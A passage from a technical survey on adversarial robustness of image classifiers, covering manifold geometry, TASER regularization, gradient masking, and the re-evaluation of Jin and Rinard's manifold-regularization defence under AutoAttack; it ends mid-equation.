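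Real photographs do not lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 directions for 95%. Pope and colleagues estimate the dimension at only 13 to 26, but a curved manifold is expected to extend in more directions than its dimension. A direction that is normal to a curved manifold at one image may be tangent at another, so training still changes the weights along it. The other 2,856 directions share the last 5% of the variance, and the typical spread of the data in them is about 23 times smaller than in the first 98. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the spread in its direction, so training changes the weights along these directions slowly. Whether the theorems extend to curved manifolds is an open problem.

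### Do attacks leave the manifold?

Measuring how far adversarial examples lie from M requires knowing M. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built FONTS, a data set for which M is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, then searched over the transformations for the point of M nearest to each adversarial example.

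The point on M nearest the perturbed image was almost always the original image, so the distance to M was essentially the length of the perturbation, which was therefore nearly perpendicular to M. Stutz and colleagues got the same result on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated M near each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours.

This is partly because an image in FONTS has 784 pixels and only six transformation parameters, so a random direction would also look orthogonal to M. The result shows that an attack can succeed without moving along M, but not that attacks are biased toward normal directions.

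In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) varied the codimension D − d, the number of normal directions, by placing the same data in spaces of increasing dimension. The data lie on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. They measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the normal directions. The last column gives the share expected from random directions, which follows from the geometry of the sphere.

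| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

In codimensions 1 and 10, the attack's perturbations clearly lean towards normal directions. In codimension 1, the only normal direction points towards or away from the other circle, so moving along it is the shortest way to the other class. By codimension 500, the perturbations are slightly less normal than random ones, and the angle is no longer informative.

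A better piece of evidence from the same experiment is that the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose, averaged over 20 training runs. The circles, the gap between them and the density of the data had not changed. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstood the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. If ν is perpendicular to the plane of the circles, then

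$$\lVert x+\nu-x_i\rVert^2=\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2+\lVert\nu\rVert^2$$

for every training point x_i. All the distances grow together and the nearest point stays the same. High codimension does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable, then. It gives a network more directions in which to have an unwanted slope.

High codimension also makes it harder to cover the neighbourhood of M with data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how much of the region within ε of M is covered by balls of radius ε around the training points. For a flat two-dimensional M, with a grid of training points just dense enough for the balls to cover M itself, their upper bound on the share of the volume covered is π/D, or about 0.1% for D = 3,072. Most of the volume lies close to distance ε from M, where each ball contains only points almost directly above its centre. A classifier that is stable at every training point may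 therefore be unstable at test points between them. When they adversarially trained networks on two parallel planes, they still found adversarial examples within the training radius, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew.

### Errors on the manifold itself

Normal directions are only part of the explanation. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used data with only one normal direction at each point. The two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, so d = 499. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points.

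They then ran a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so it never leaves M or changes the true class. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem about spheres. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√D, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's area lies close to any given equator. Even errors gathered around one pole must extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the area, which puts them close to most other points. At D = 500, the formula gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one in ten million. Like the spikes in the previous section,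 the errors occupy a negligible share of the data but lie near most of it.

Training can even create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues initialized a simpler network with weights that classified both spheres perfectly, then trained it further. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres are undersampled, and stress that adversarial examples also exist when a network classifies the manifold perfectly. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that an idealised model with the right symmetries built in, here rotation, cannot make errors on the spheres. Both points are compatible with the experiment, but they suggest that errors on M come from too little data or too little built-in knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found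 no such errors when they repeated the training in 90 or fewer dimensions.

Stutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. They looked for adversarial examples on M by changing the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. These examples were much harder to find and showed meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of these attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed, except in networks with adversarial training.

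Manifold regularization mainly lowers test error when labels are scarce. If Stutz and colleagues' result carries over, the regularization should also reduce errors on the manifold but have little effect on an attacker who can change pixels freely. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) draws a related distinction between where vulnerable points lie on M and how an attack reaches the boundary through the ambient space.

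### Penalizing the slope in every direction

The obvious remedy is to penalize the full gradient. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, and the penalty is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert J_f(x_i)\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of its squared entries averaged over the training points. In the example with tanh(x₁) + Kx₂ it contributes K², so training now has a reason to shrink K. It also reaches the leftover weights w_i^⊥, because they are part of the full gradient even at a data point.

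The penalty is still an average, so it permits steep slopes at a few points. It also measures the slope only at the data. If we replace Kx₂ with Ax₂², the normal slope is 2Ax₂, which is zero everywhere on the line, so the full gradient at the data does not depend on A. With A = 10,000, a step of 0.03 off the line changes the output by 9. Even a gradient bound in all D directions at every point of M does not limit how much a short step off M changes the output, unless something also limits how fast the gradient changes.

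The Jacobian penalty also treats all directions alike. A classifier has to change in some tangent directions to tell the classes apart, and a strong penalty flattens it in those directions too.

### Using the density to find the normal directions

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, penalize normal slopes more heavily without having to estimate the tangent directions. They use the score ∇log p(x), the gradient of the logarithm of the data density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. If the data are scattered tightly around M, the score points back towards M and is roughly normal to it. The method combines the score with the derivatives of a single output f, such as the margin between the correct class and the others:

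$$\mathcal L_pf(x)=\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the second derivatives in all D directions. The penalty is the average of (L_p f)² over the data.

In the two-variable example, suppose x₂ is Gaussian with standard deviation τ and independent of x₁, instead of exactly zero. The score in the x₂ direction is then −x₂/τ². The table gives what each normal term contributes to the two penalties, with values for τ = 0.01.

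| Term in f | Jacobian penalty | TASER penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kx₂ | K² | K²/τ² = 10,000 K² |
| Ax₂² | 4A²τ² = 0.0004 A² | 8A² |

The penalty on a slope normal to M increases as the layer of data around M gets thinner. The Laplacian also heavily penalizes the curved term, which adds little to the Jacobian penalty.

Kozyra and Reinert tested this on noisy data around a sphere lying in 40 of 80 dimensions, where the exact score is known. They used TASERLight, a version that needs less computation, drops the Laplacian and penalizes only the variation of the score term. At a distance of 0.5 from the sphere in the other 40 dimensions, it reduced the average normal gradient from 0.827 to 0.055. The tangent gradient stayed about the same, at 6.217 compared with 6.117. A strong Jacobian penalty reduced both gradients.

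### Why the stability bound is not pointwise

TASER comes with a guarantee about changes in the data distribution. Let q be the distribution of inputs after a shift or an attack, and measure its distance from p by the χ² divergence

$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_p\Big[\Big(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

For every q with χ² divergence at most ρ²,

$$\big|\mathbb E_q[\mathcal L_pf]\big|\;\le\;\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_p\big[(\mathcal L_pf)^2\big]} .$$

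The bound follows from integration by parts, which shows that, under mild conditions, L_p f averages to zero over p. Its average over q therefore equals the average over p of (q/p − 1) L_p f, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound. If p also satisfies a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any function is at most a constant 1/κ times its average squared gradient, then the average of f itself changes by at most ρ/κ times the same square root.

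Both bounds concern averages over q, whereas ε-stability concerns one input. Applying them to a single attacked image requires a q that puts all its probability on one point, and the χ² divergence of such a q from any smooth density is infinite. The divergence is also infinite if the data lie exactly on M and the attack leaves it, because q then puts probability where p has none. The bounds therefore do not limit the effect of the perturbations that Kx₂ makes dangerous.

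Thickening the manifold makes the divergence finite but not small. If an attack moves every input by δ in the x₂ direction, the divergence is e^(δ²/τ²) − 1. With τ = 0.01, a shift of 0.03 gives ρ ≈ 90, and a shift of 0.1 gives ρ ≈ 5 × 10²¹. The guarantee is useful for shifts no larger than the natural scatter of the data. Kozyra and Reinert state that it does not directly guarantee adversarial robustness.

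### TASER under attack

The method could still help in practice. Kozyra and Reinert trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without TASER and attacked it at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They took the score from an existing diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Besides PGD training, they used two variants of adversarial training: TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The table shows percentages.

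| Training | Clean accuracy, without → with TASER | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 → 70.9 | 0.0 → 10.6 |
| PGD | 66.0 → 65.6 | 17.8 → 26.2 |
| TRADES | 67.1 → 65.6 | 18.9 → 27.7 |
| TRADES + AWP | 67.9 → 68.9 | 27.3 → 29.9 |
| MART | 64.1 → 63.3 | 18.4 → 28.3 |
| MART + AWP | 67.0 → 66.1 | 25.7 → 31.2 |

TASER improved every method, including under an attack that uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Without adversarial training, however, robust accuracy reached only 10.6%, and clean accuracy fell by seven points. The comparison does not include a Jacobian penalty, so the gain may come from general smoothing rather than from targeting normal directions.

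A separate test on corrupted MNIST digits suggests that both the direction and the length of the score vectors matter. Accuracy was 78.8% without a penalty and 86.4% with TASER. When Kozyra and Reinert rotated every score vector by 90° but kept its length, accuracy was 82.6%, so about half of the gain remained.

These CIFAR-10 networks were trained without data augmentation, which usually means randomly flipping and cropping the training images. In another set of TRADES runs, TASER raised AutoAttack accuracy from 22.0% to 29.4% without augmentation and from 28.7% to 30.0% with flips alone, but lowered it from 34.4% to 25.7% with flips and crops. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the diffusion model's score does not fit the altered images, but they did not isolate the cause. TRADES with flips and crops but no TASER was more robust than any of the networks trained with TASER.

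## Did manifold regularization work as a defence against adversarial examples?

Jin and Rinard tested manifold regularization as a defence in two versions of their 2020 paper. The March version reported very high robust accuracy, but a stronger attack cut it to almost zero. The September version reported a much lower figure, which has held up far better.

### The March 2020 result

In March, Jin and Rinard reported 90.91% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 70.08% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They attacked each image using PGD with 200 steps of size 2/255 and ten random restarts. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the usual point of comparison, had 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Jin and Rinard's network seemed better on both measures, and it took about 3 GPU hours to train, compared with 80 for adversarial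 training.

The researchers released the network and invited others to attack it. The page for their code, *adversarial regularization* (2020), gives its accuracy as 90.84% on unaltered images, 72.13% under 20 steps of PGD and 71.22% under 200. The small difference between 20 and 200 steps may mean that a longer attack would find little more, but it may also mean that the attack got stuck.

AutoAttack lowered the released network's robust accuracy to 1.35%. RobustBench ranks the network 95th of 99 entries at this radius, and the last entry is an ordinarily trained network with 0%. An older list kept by AutoAttack's creators, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, gives the network's reported robust accuracy as 71.22%. The gap of almost 70 points is the largest among the 44 CIFAR-10 networks on that list for ℓ∞ attacks. On 10,000 test images, the network classified about 7,000 correctly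 under PGD but not under AutoAttack.

The 1.35% figure is hard to dispute because each successful attack yields a specific image, within the permitted radius, that the network misclassifies, and anyone with the network can check it. It is still unclear why PGD missed so many of these images.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because so many published defences had failed under later attacks. They blame two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its loss function, and also the habit of relying on a single kind of attack. AutoAttack runs four:

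- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then continues from the best point so far. It tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss and aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It uses the gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss.
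- Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein found that each of these attacks failed badly on some networks, but at least one of the four always worked well. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Overestimates like Jin and Rinard's were common, though theirs was unusually large.

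### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. In some networks, this gradient gives no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Gomes (2022) calls this gradient masking in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. It makes an unstable network look stable when tested with PGD.

The cross-entropy loss can cause masking by itself. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

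$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla f_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla f_i .$$

If the correct class scores far above the others, p_y is close to 1, and the other probabilities and all the coefficients are close to 0. A small gradient alone would not stop PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, because each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds e^(−104) to exactly zero, so if the correct class leads by 104 or more, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can create such a lead without changing any prediction.

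Croce and Hein demonstrated this with a network that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective, even though it didn't change the network's predictions.

Their alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem. For a correctly classified image it is

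$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{f_y-f_{(2)}}{f_y-f_{(3)}},$$

where f₍₂₎ and f₍₃₎ are the second and third highest scores. A constant factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Masking can also come from an uneven loss surface. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several masked networks and found that it rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell, so a single large step in that direction overshoots the peak.

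### Was the cause ever established?

PGD most likely missed the adversarial examples because of gradient masking, but nobody seems to have published a diagnosis of this network. RobustBench lists the score without an explanation.

Separate scores for the four attacks would help show whether Jin and Rinard's network relies on masking, but both public lists give only the combined result. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) suggests comparing attacks that follow the gradient of the usual loss with the others. A defence called GAIR-AT kept about 63% accuracy under APGD but only 46% to 55% under the other three attacks, which indicates masking. In a more extreme case, a defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but fell to zero under APGD-DLR.

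Gomes describes further signs of masking: attacks that don't use gradients do better than those that do, accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the perturbation, or accuracy doesn't drop as the radius grows. Gomes checked for these signs in other networks but not in this one.

A poor step size probably can't explain a 70-point gap, though it is the main alternative explanation. Across the 43 ℓ∞ networks that Croce and Hein used for comparison, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which adapts its step size. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss.

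### The revised method

In September, Jin and Rinard presented the method as a way to train locally stable networks. They acknowledged openly that the ordinary graph penalty is not enough for this, and replaced it with a method in four steps:

1. Resample around each input. Add small random perturbations to each training image, so that every image has close neighbours.
2. Drop the long edges. Keep only the links between perturbed copies of the same image.
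3. Use two opposite corners. Draw a vector ρ whose entries are all +ε or −ε at random, and penalize the squared difference between the outputs at x + ρ and x − ρ.
4. Compare the hidden layers as well. Penalize ReLU units that are active at one of these corners and inactive at the other.

The method still computes the ordinary classification loss on the image itself. Each training example therefore needs three evaluations of the network, which can run in parallel, but no search for adversarial examples. The method draws a new ρ each time, so it samples many corners around each image during training.

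Dropping the long edges approximates the resampled graph well because, at a bandwidth suited to the perturbation ball, even 50,000 edges between typical CIFAR-10 images have a combined weight of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. All pairs of opposite corners are the same distance apart, so their weights are equal and the method can omit the weights.

However, this approximation removes most of the penalty's dependence on the data manifold. The graph becomes a set of separate pairs, one for each image, so the penalty no longer depends on how the images lie relative to each other. The manifold matters only because the perturbation balls are centred on real images.

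The result is close to the Jacobian penalty. Suppose the network is linear throughout the ball, with Jacobian J. The outputs at the two corners then differ by 2Jρ. The entries of ρ are independent, with mean zero and variance ε², so

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x+\rho)-f(x-\rho)\rVert^2=4\varepsilon^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2 .$$

Unlike the original graph penalty, this also penalizes slopes in normal directions, but it is still an average over random perturbations and over images.

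In Gomes's tests, flattening the average slope with a Jacobian penalty alone reduced accuracy a lot and added only a little robustness. With the weakest of three penalties, a ResNet-18 had 77.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 4% under AutoAttack. With the strongest, it had 63.5% and 10%. These networks showed no clear signs of masking. The test sample was small, since all the figures are multiples of half a percentage point, but the pattern is clear enough.

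### The Hamming penalty

The fourth step compares activation patterns, which list the ReLU units active at each input. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units active at one input but not the other. If it is zero, both inputs lie in the same linear region.

Jin and Rinard want each perturbation ball to contain few linear regions. If the entire ball were one region, the gradient at x would determine stability exactly. The predicted class c would survive every perturbation in the ball if, for every other class j,

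$$f_c(x)-f_j(x)>\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\rVert_1 ,$$

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The network could not hide a steep slope elsewhere in the ball. Masking through rounding would still be possible, but not masking through an uneven surface.

The Hamming distance changes in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Jin and Rinard replace it with a smoother function of a unit's inputs ẑ and ŷ at the two corners, before the ReLU:

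$$H_\alpha(\hat z,\hat y)=\big|\tanh(\alpha\hat z)-\tanh(\alpha\hat y)\big| .$$

They set α = 8, which makes the penalty nearly zero when the unit's inputs are 2 and 1, and almost 2 when they are 1 and −1. When the inputs are 0.01 and −0.01, the unit still switches, but the penalty is only 0.16 because the change is tiny. As α grows, half the sum of the penalties over all units approaches the Hamming distance.

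The formula also gives larger inputs a lower penalty. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.02 give a penalty of 0.51, but multiplying both by ten reduces it to 0.08. If the inputs grew during training and this growth carried through to the class scores, the cross-entropy gradient could vanish, as in Croce and Hein's example. Weight decay discourages such growth. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in the March network.

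### What the revised version achieved

The table compares the two versions, with figures as percentages. The AutoAttack figure for March comes from the released network.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | March 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.91 | 69.95 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 70.08 | 40.54 |
| AutoAttack (March) or AutoAttack+ (September), ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 1.35 | 36.90 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | not reported | 57.53 |

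AutoAttack+ adds restarts and untargeted attacks to AutoAttack and needs more computation. Its September figure was only 3.6 points lower than PGD's, similar to the 3-point drop from the reported figure to the AutoAttack figure for Mądry and colleagues' network. There is no longer a large gap that would suggest masking. The 36.90% is still an upper estimate, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of several models.

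Both penalties contributed. When Jin and Rinard kept only one, robust accuracy was 20.11% or 24.87%, depending on which. The two plausibly work better together because the Hamming penalty can detect changes that the output penalty misses. Suppose that near an image x the output changes as |w·(x′ − x)|. The output is the same at x + ρ and x − ρ, so the output penalty is zero however steep the function is. A ReLU network computes an absolute value with two units, one active on each side of x. Both units switch between x + ρ and x − ρ, so the Hamming penalty is not zero.

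Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 21 points between the two versions. In March, Jin and Rinard's network was both robust and unusually accurate, so they suggested that training for stability finds fundamentally different solutions from adversarial training. The September network doesn't support this argument, because its accuracy on unaltered images is well below the 87.14% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

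The September network does better if we look at stability separately from accuracy. Of the images it classifies correctly, it withstands AutoAttack+ on 36.90/69.95, or about 53%. Mądry and colleagues' network withstands AutoAttack on 44.04/87.14, or about 51%. The comparison somewhat favours the less accurate network, because the images it gets right are probably easier. Even so, the two networks are similarly stable on images they classify correctly, so most of the September network's disadvantage in robust accuracy comes from mistakes it makes without any attack. This partly supports Jin and Rinard's hypothesis that a penalty without adversarial examples can produce stability, but casts doubt on the idea that stability and accuracy can be optimised separately without one harming the other.

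### The claim about verified accuracy

Jin and Rinard also proved stability for a much smaller network, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 128 hidden units. They verified robust accuracy of 21.04% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

The verifier treats the network as a set of linear equations with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that might switch within the ball. It then searches for an adversarial example or proves that none exists. A network with few switching units needs fewer of these variables, so it is much faster to check. The Hamming penalty discourages switching, although it measures only switches between random corners of the ball. An image counts as verified only if the solver finishes the proof within 120 seconds, so 21.04% is a lower bound on the small network's robust accuracy.

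This is the best evidence that the method can produce real stability, because gradient masking can't inflate a proven result. However, the result does not carry over to the large network, which has no comparable proof.

Jin and Rinard's abstract describes 21% as the state of the art for verified accuracy at this radius, but their own table includes higher scores from certified training, which computes a guaranteed bound on the network's outputs over each ball and trains the network to improve it. RobustBench lists one such network, from a 2020 conference paper, with 32.24% provable robust accuracy. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that certification had produced better lower bounds, but they distinguish it from verification, which applies a general solver to a finished network. Their result may have been the best obtained by verification.

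### Random corners are not worst corners

The output penalty uses corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which are the points farthest from x. For a linear function, the worst perturbation is also at a corner. But a ball in 3,072 dimensions has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and a random corner is almost never close to the worst one.

Take a linear function w·x. Moving from x to x + ρ changes it by

$$w\cdot\rho=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{D}\pm w_i .$$

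With random signs, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. An attacker chooses each sign to match w_i, so that no terms cancel and the change is ε‖w‖₁. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\le\sqrt D=\sqrt{3072}\approx55 .$$

It reaches 55 if all the weights have the same size and is about 44 if they follow a normal distribution. It is 1 only if the function depends on a single colour value.

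For example, suppose every weight is +0.05 or −0.05 and ε = 8/255. A random corner typically changes the output by about 0.09, but the worst corner changes it by 4.8. A network could therefore pass almost every random test and still be very easy to attack.

Drawing more corners doesn't help much. With weights of equal size, the chance that a random pair of opposite corners reaches a tenth of the worst change is about 3 in 100 million. Two hundred passes through the CIFAR-10 training set would produce ten million pairs, and probably none would reach that tenth. The chance of reaching half the worst change is below 10⁻¹⁶⁵.

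The penalty does give some control over the worst case if the function is linear. The average squared difference between opposite corners is 4ε²‖w‖₂², and the worst change from x is at most ε√D‖w‖₂. To guarantee that the worst change is below 1, the typical difference between opposite corners must be below 2/55, or about 0.036. If random corners were as bad as the worst ones, a difference of 2 would be small enough, so the guarantee requires the squared penalty to be about 3,072 times lower. Lowering it that far is likely to flatten the function in useful directions too, which would fit with the September network's large loss of accuracy.

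The same calculation suggests why the defence did better against ℓ2 attacks. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of radius 0.5 changes w·x by 0.5‖w‖₂, and the penalty controls ‖w‖₂. This change is about 16 times the typical change at a random corner, compared with up to 55 times for the worst ℓ∞ perturbation.

Even the factor of 55 is not guaranteed for a nonlinear network, because the function can have a steep region that random corners almost never reach, like the narrow cones that average energy fails to detect.

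### Do two corners cover the ball?

Jin and Rinard give a geometric argument for using corners. They argue that if every pair of points in a set has Hamming distance at most c, the same bound holds throughout the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. It would then be enough to sample points whose convex hull covers the ball.

The argument is correct for c = 0. In the first layer, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. If it has the same state at all the sampled points, it has that state everywhere in their convex hull. The first layer is then linear on the hull, so the second layer's units also have flat boundaries there, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

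The claim is false in deep networks when c is above zero. Let t be the position along the line between the two corners, with t = −1 at x − ρ, 0 at the image x and 1 at x + ρ. In one counterexample, the first layer has two units, max(0, t) and max(0, −t), which add up to |t|. The second layer has 100 units, each computing max(0, ½ − |t|). Only the two first-layer units differ between the corners, so the Hamming distance between the corners is 2. But all 100 second-layer units are active at x and inactive at both corners, and one first-layer unit also differs between x and each corner, so the Hamming distance from x to either corner is 101.

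If the output is the sum of the second layer, it is 50 at the image x and 0 at both corners. The output penalty is still zero, and the Hamming penalty involves only two of the 102 units, because neither penalty compares the corners with x.

With more than two points, the claim fails even in a single layer. Take the four vertices of a tetrahedron and four units, one for each face. Each unit is inactive on its face, close to it and beyond it, and active everywhere else. Each vertex lies on three faces, so it activates only the unit for the opposite face. Any two vertices therefore have Hamming distance 2. The centre activates all four units, so its Hamming distance from every vertex is 3.

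The convex hull of two corners is also much too small, because it is only the line segment between them. Covering the whole ball would require all 2³⁰⁷² corners, since no corner lies in the convex hull of other points of the cube. So even a Hamming distance of zero between x + ρ and x − ρ proves only that the network is linear along that segment. Over many draws, the penalty tests many such segments, but not the regions between them.

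### Cost and performance against other attacks

The method's short training time is an advantage over adversarial training with PGD, which Jin and Rinard estimate takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Faster forms of adversarial training weaken this advantage. RobustBench lists one that uses the same kind of 18-layer network and reaches 83.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.21% under AutoAttack, both higher than the September results.

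Another advantage is that the training does not target a particular attack. Jin and Rinard report resistance to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations and to Wasserstein perturbations, which shift brightness between nearby pixels. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested this independently with a released version that classified 72.14% of unaltered images correctly. They compared 16 defended networks under nine kinds of attack, including colour changes and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths each.

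Dai and colleagues scored each network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. Jin and Rinard's network ranked between fourth and sixth of 16 on its average score, although it was the only one trained without adversarial examples. It ranked third on its lowest score, but that score was only 2.47, and no network's lowest score was above 3.30. Some attacks used ℓ∞ radii up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The network's high rank therefore reflects both how badly every defence did in the worst case and the range of attacks it resisted.

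*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) still compares two perturbed copies of an image, but uses the worst pair instead of a random one. Its penalty is the largest distance between the class scores of any two points in the perturbation set, and training estimates this distance by searching for the pair that produces it. The paper combines this penalty with adversarial training, so it needs more computation than random sampling. In Dai and colleagues' worst-case ranking, a network trained this way came first with a score of 3.30, ahead of a network trained with the same form of adversarial training but without the penalty, which scored 3.04.

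## Can the averaged penalty be turned into a bound at every point?

Jin and Rinard's penalties average over images and random corners, so a steep slope can remain after training if few corners reach it. Cerviño and colleagues replace the average over the data manifold M with a maximum. They look for the function with the smallest maximum gradient along M among those that fit the data well enough. Solving this problem leads to a form of manifold regularization whose weights shift towards the points where the function is steepest.

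### From the largest gradient to a weighted average

Let ℓ be the loss on one example and τ the average loss that the user is willing to accept. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\;\rho\ge0}\ \rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\,[\ell(f(x),y)]\le\tau,\qquad \lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\ \text{ for almost every }x\in\mathcal M .$$

The square root of ρ is the Lipschitz constant of f along M. The second constraint is really infinitely many constraints, one for each point. The usual way to handle constraints is to give each one a multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking it. If ν is the multiplier for the loss and λ(x) the multiplier for the gradient at x, the objective with these prices added is

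$$\rho+\nu\big(\mathbb E[\ell]-\tau\big)+\int_{\mathcal M}\lambda(x)\big(\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2-\rho\big)\,d\mu(x).$$

The terms containing ρ add up to ρ(1 − ∫λ dμ). If λ averages more than 1 over the data, a large ρ drives the total to minus infinity. If it averages less than 1, raising λ can only increase the total. The best weights therefore average exactly 1, ρ drops out, and the Lagrangian becomes

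$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda)=\nu\big(\mathbb E[\ell]-\tau\big)+\int_{\mathcal M}\lambda(x)\,\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2\,d\mu(x).$$

In the dual problem, θ minimises L while ν and λ maximise it. For a fixed f, the maximising λ puts all its weight where f is steepest, so the weighted average equals the largest squared gradient. Manifold regularization is the special case in which λ is fixed at 1 everywhere and the integral is the ordinary average energy.

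### An example with two points

Suppose the squared gradients at two data points are 1 and 9. With equal weights, their average is 5. The update adds a small multiple of each squared gradient, here 0.1, to that point's weight, so the weights (1, 1) become (1.1, 1.9). Subtracting 0.5 from both restores the average weight of 1 and gives (0.6, 1.4), so the weighted average of the squared gradients rises to (0.6 × 1 + 1.4 × 9)/2 = 6.6. If f stayed the same, the next two updates would give weights of (0.2, 1.8) and (0, 2), and the weighted average would rise to 8.2 and then to 9, the largest squared gradient.

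In training, f changes too, because a heavier weight penalises the slope at the second point more. Suppose f has to rise by 10, with slope g₁ over a stretch of length 1 containing the first point and slope g₂ over a stretch of length 3 containing the second, so g₁ + 3g₂ = 10. Minimising the equally weighted average of the squared slopes gives slopes of 1 and 3, the gradients we started with. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the minimum is at g₁ = g₂ = 2.5. Both squared gradients are then 6.25, so the weights stop changing.

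Reweighting has lowered the largest squared gradient from 9 to 6.25 but raised the average from 5 to 6.25. The ordinary penalty allowed a steeper slope on the second stretch because that stretch has fewer data per unit of length. The reweighted solution is a straight line and, like the solution from Lipschitz learning, does not depend on the density along M.

### The training algorithm

In each round, the algorithm takes one or more gradient steps on the network and then adjusts the multipliers:

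$$\begin{aligned}
\theta&\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\nu,\lambda),\\
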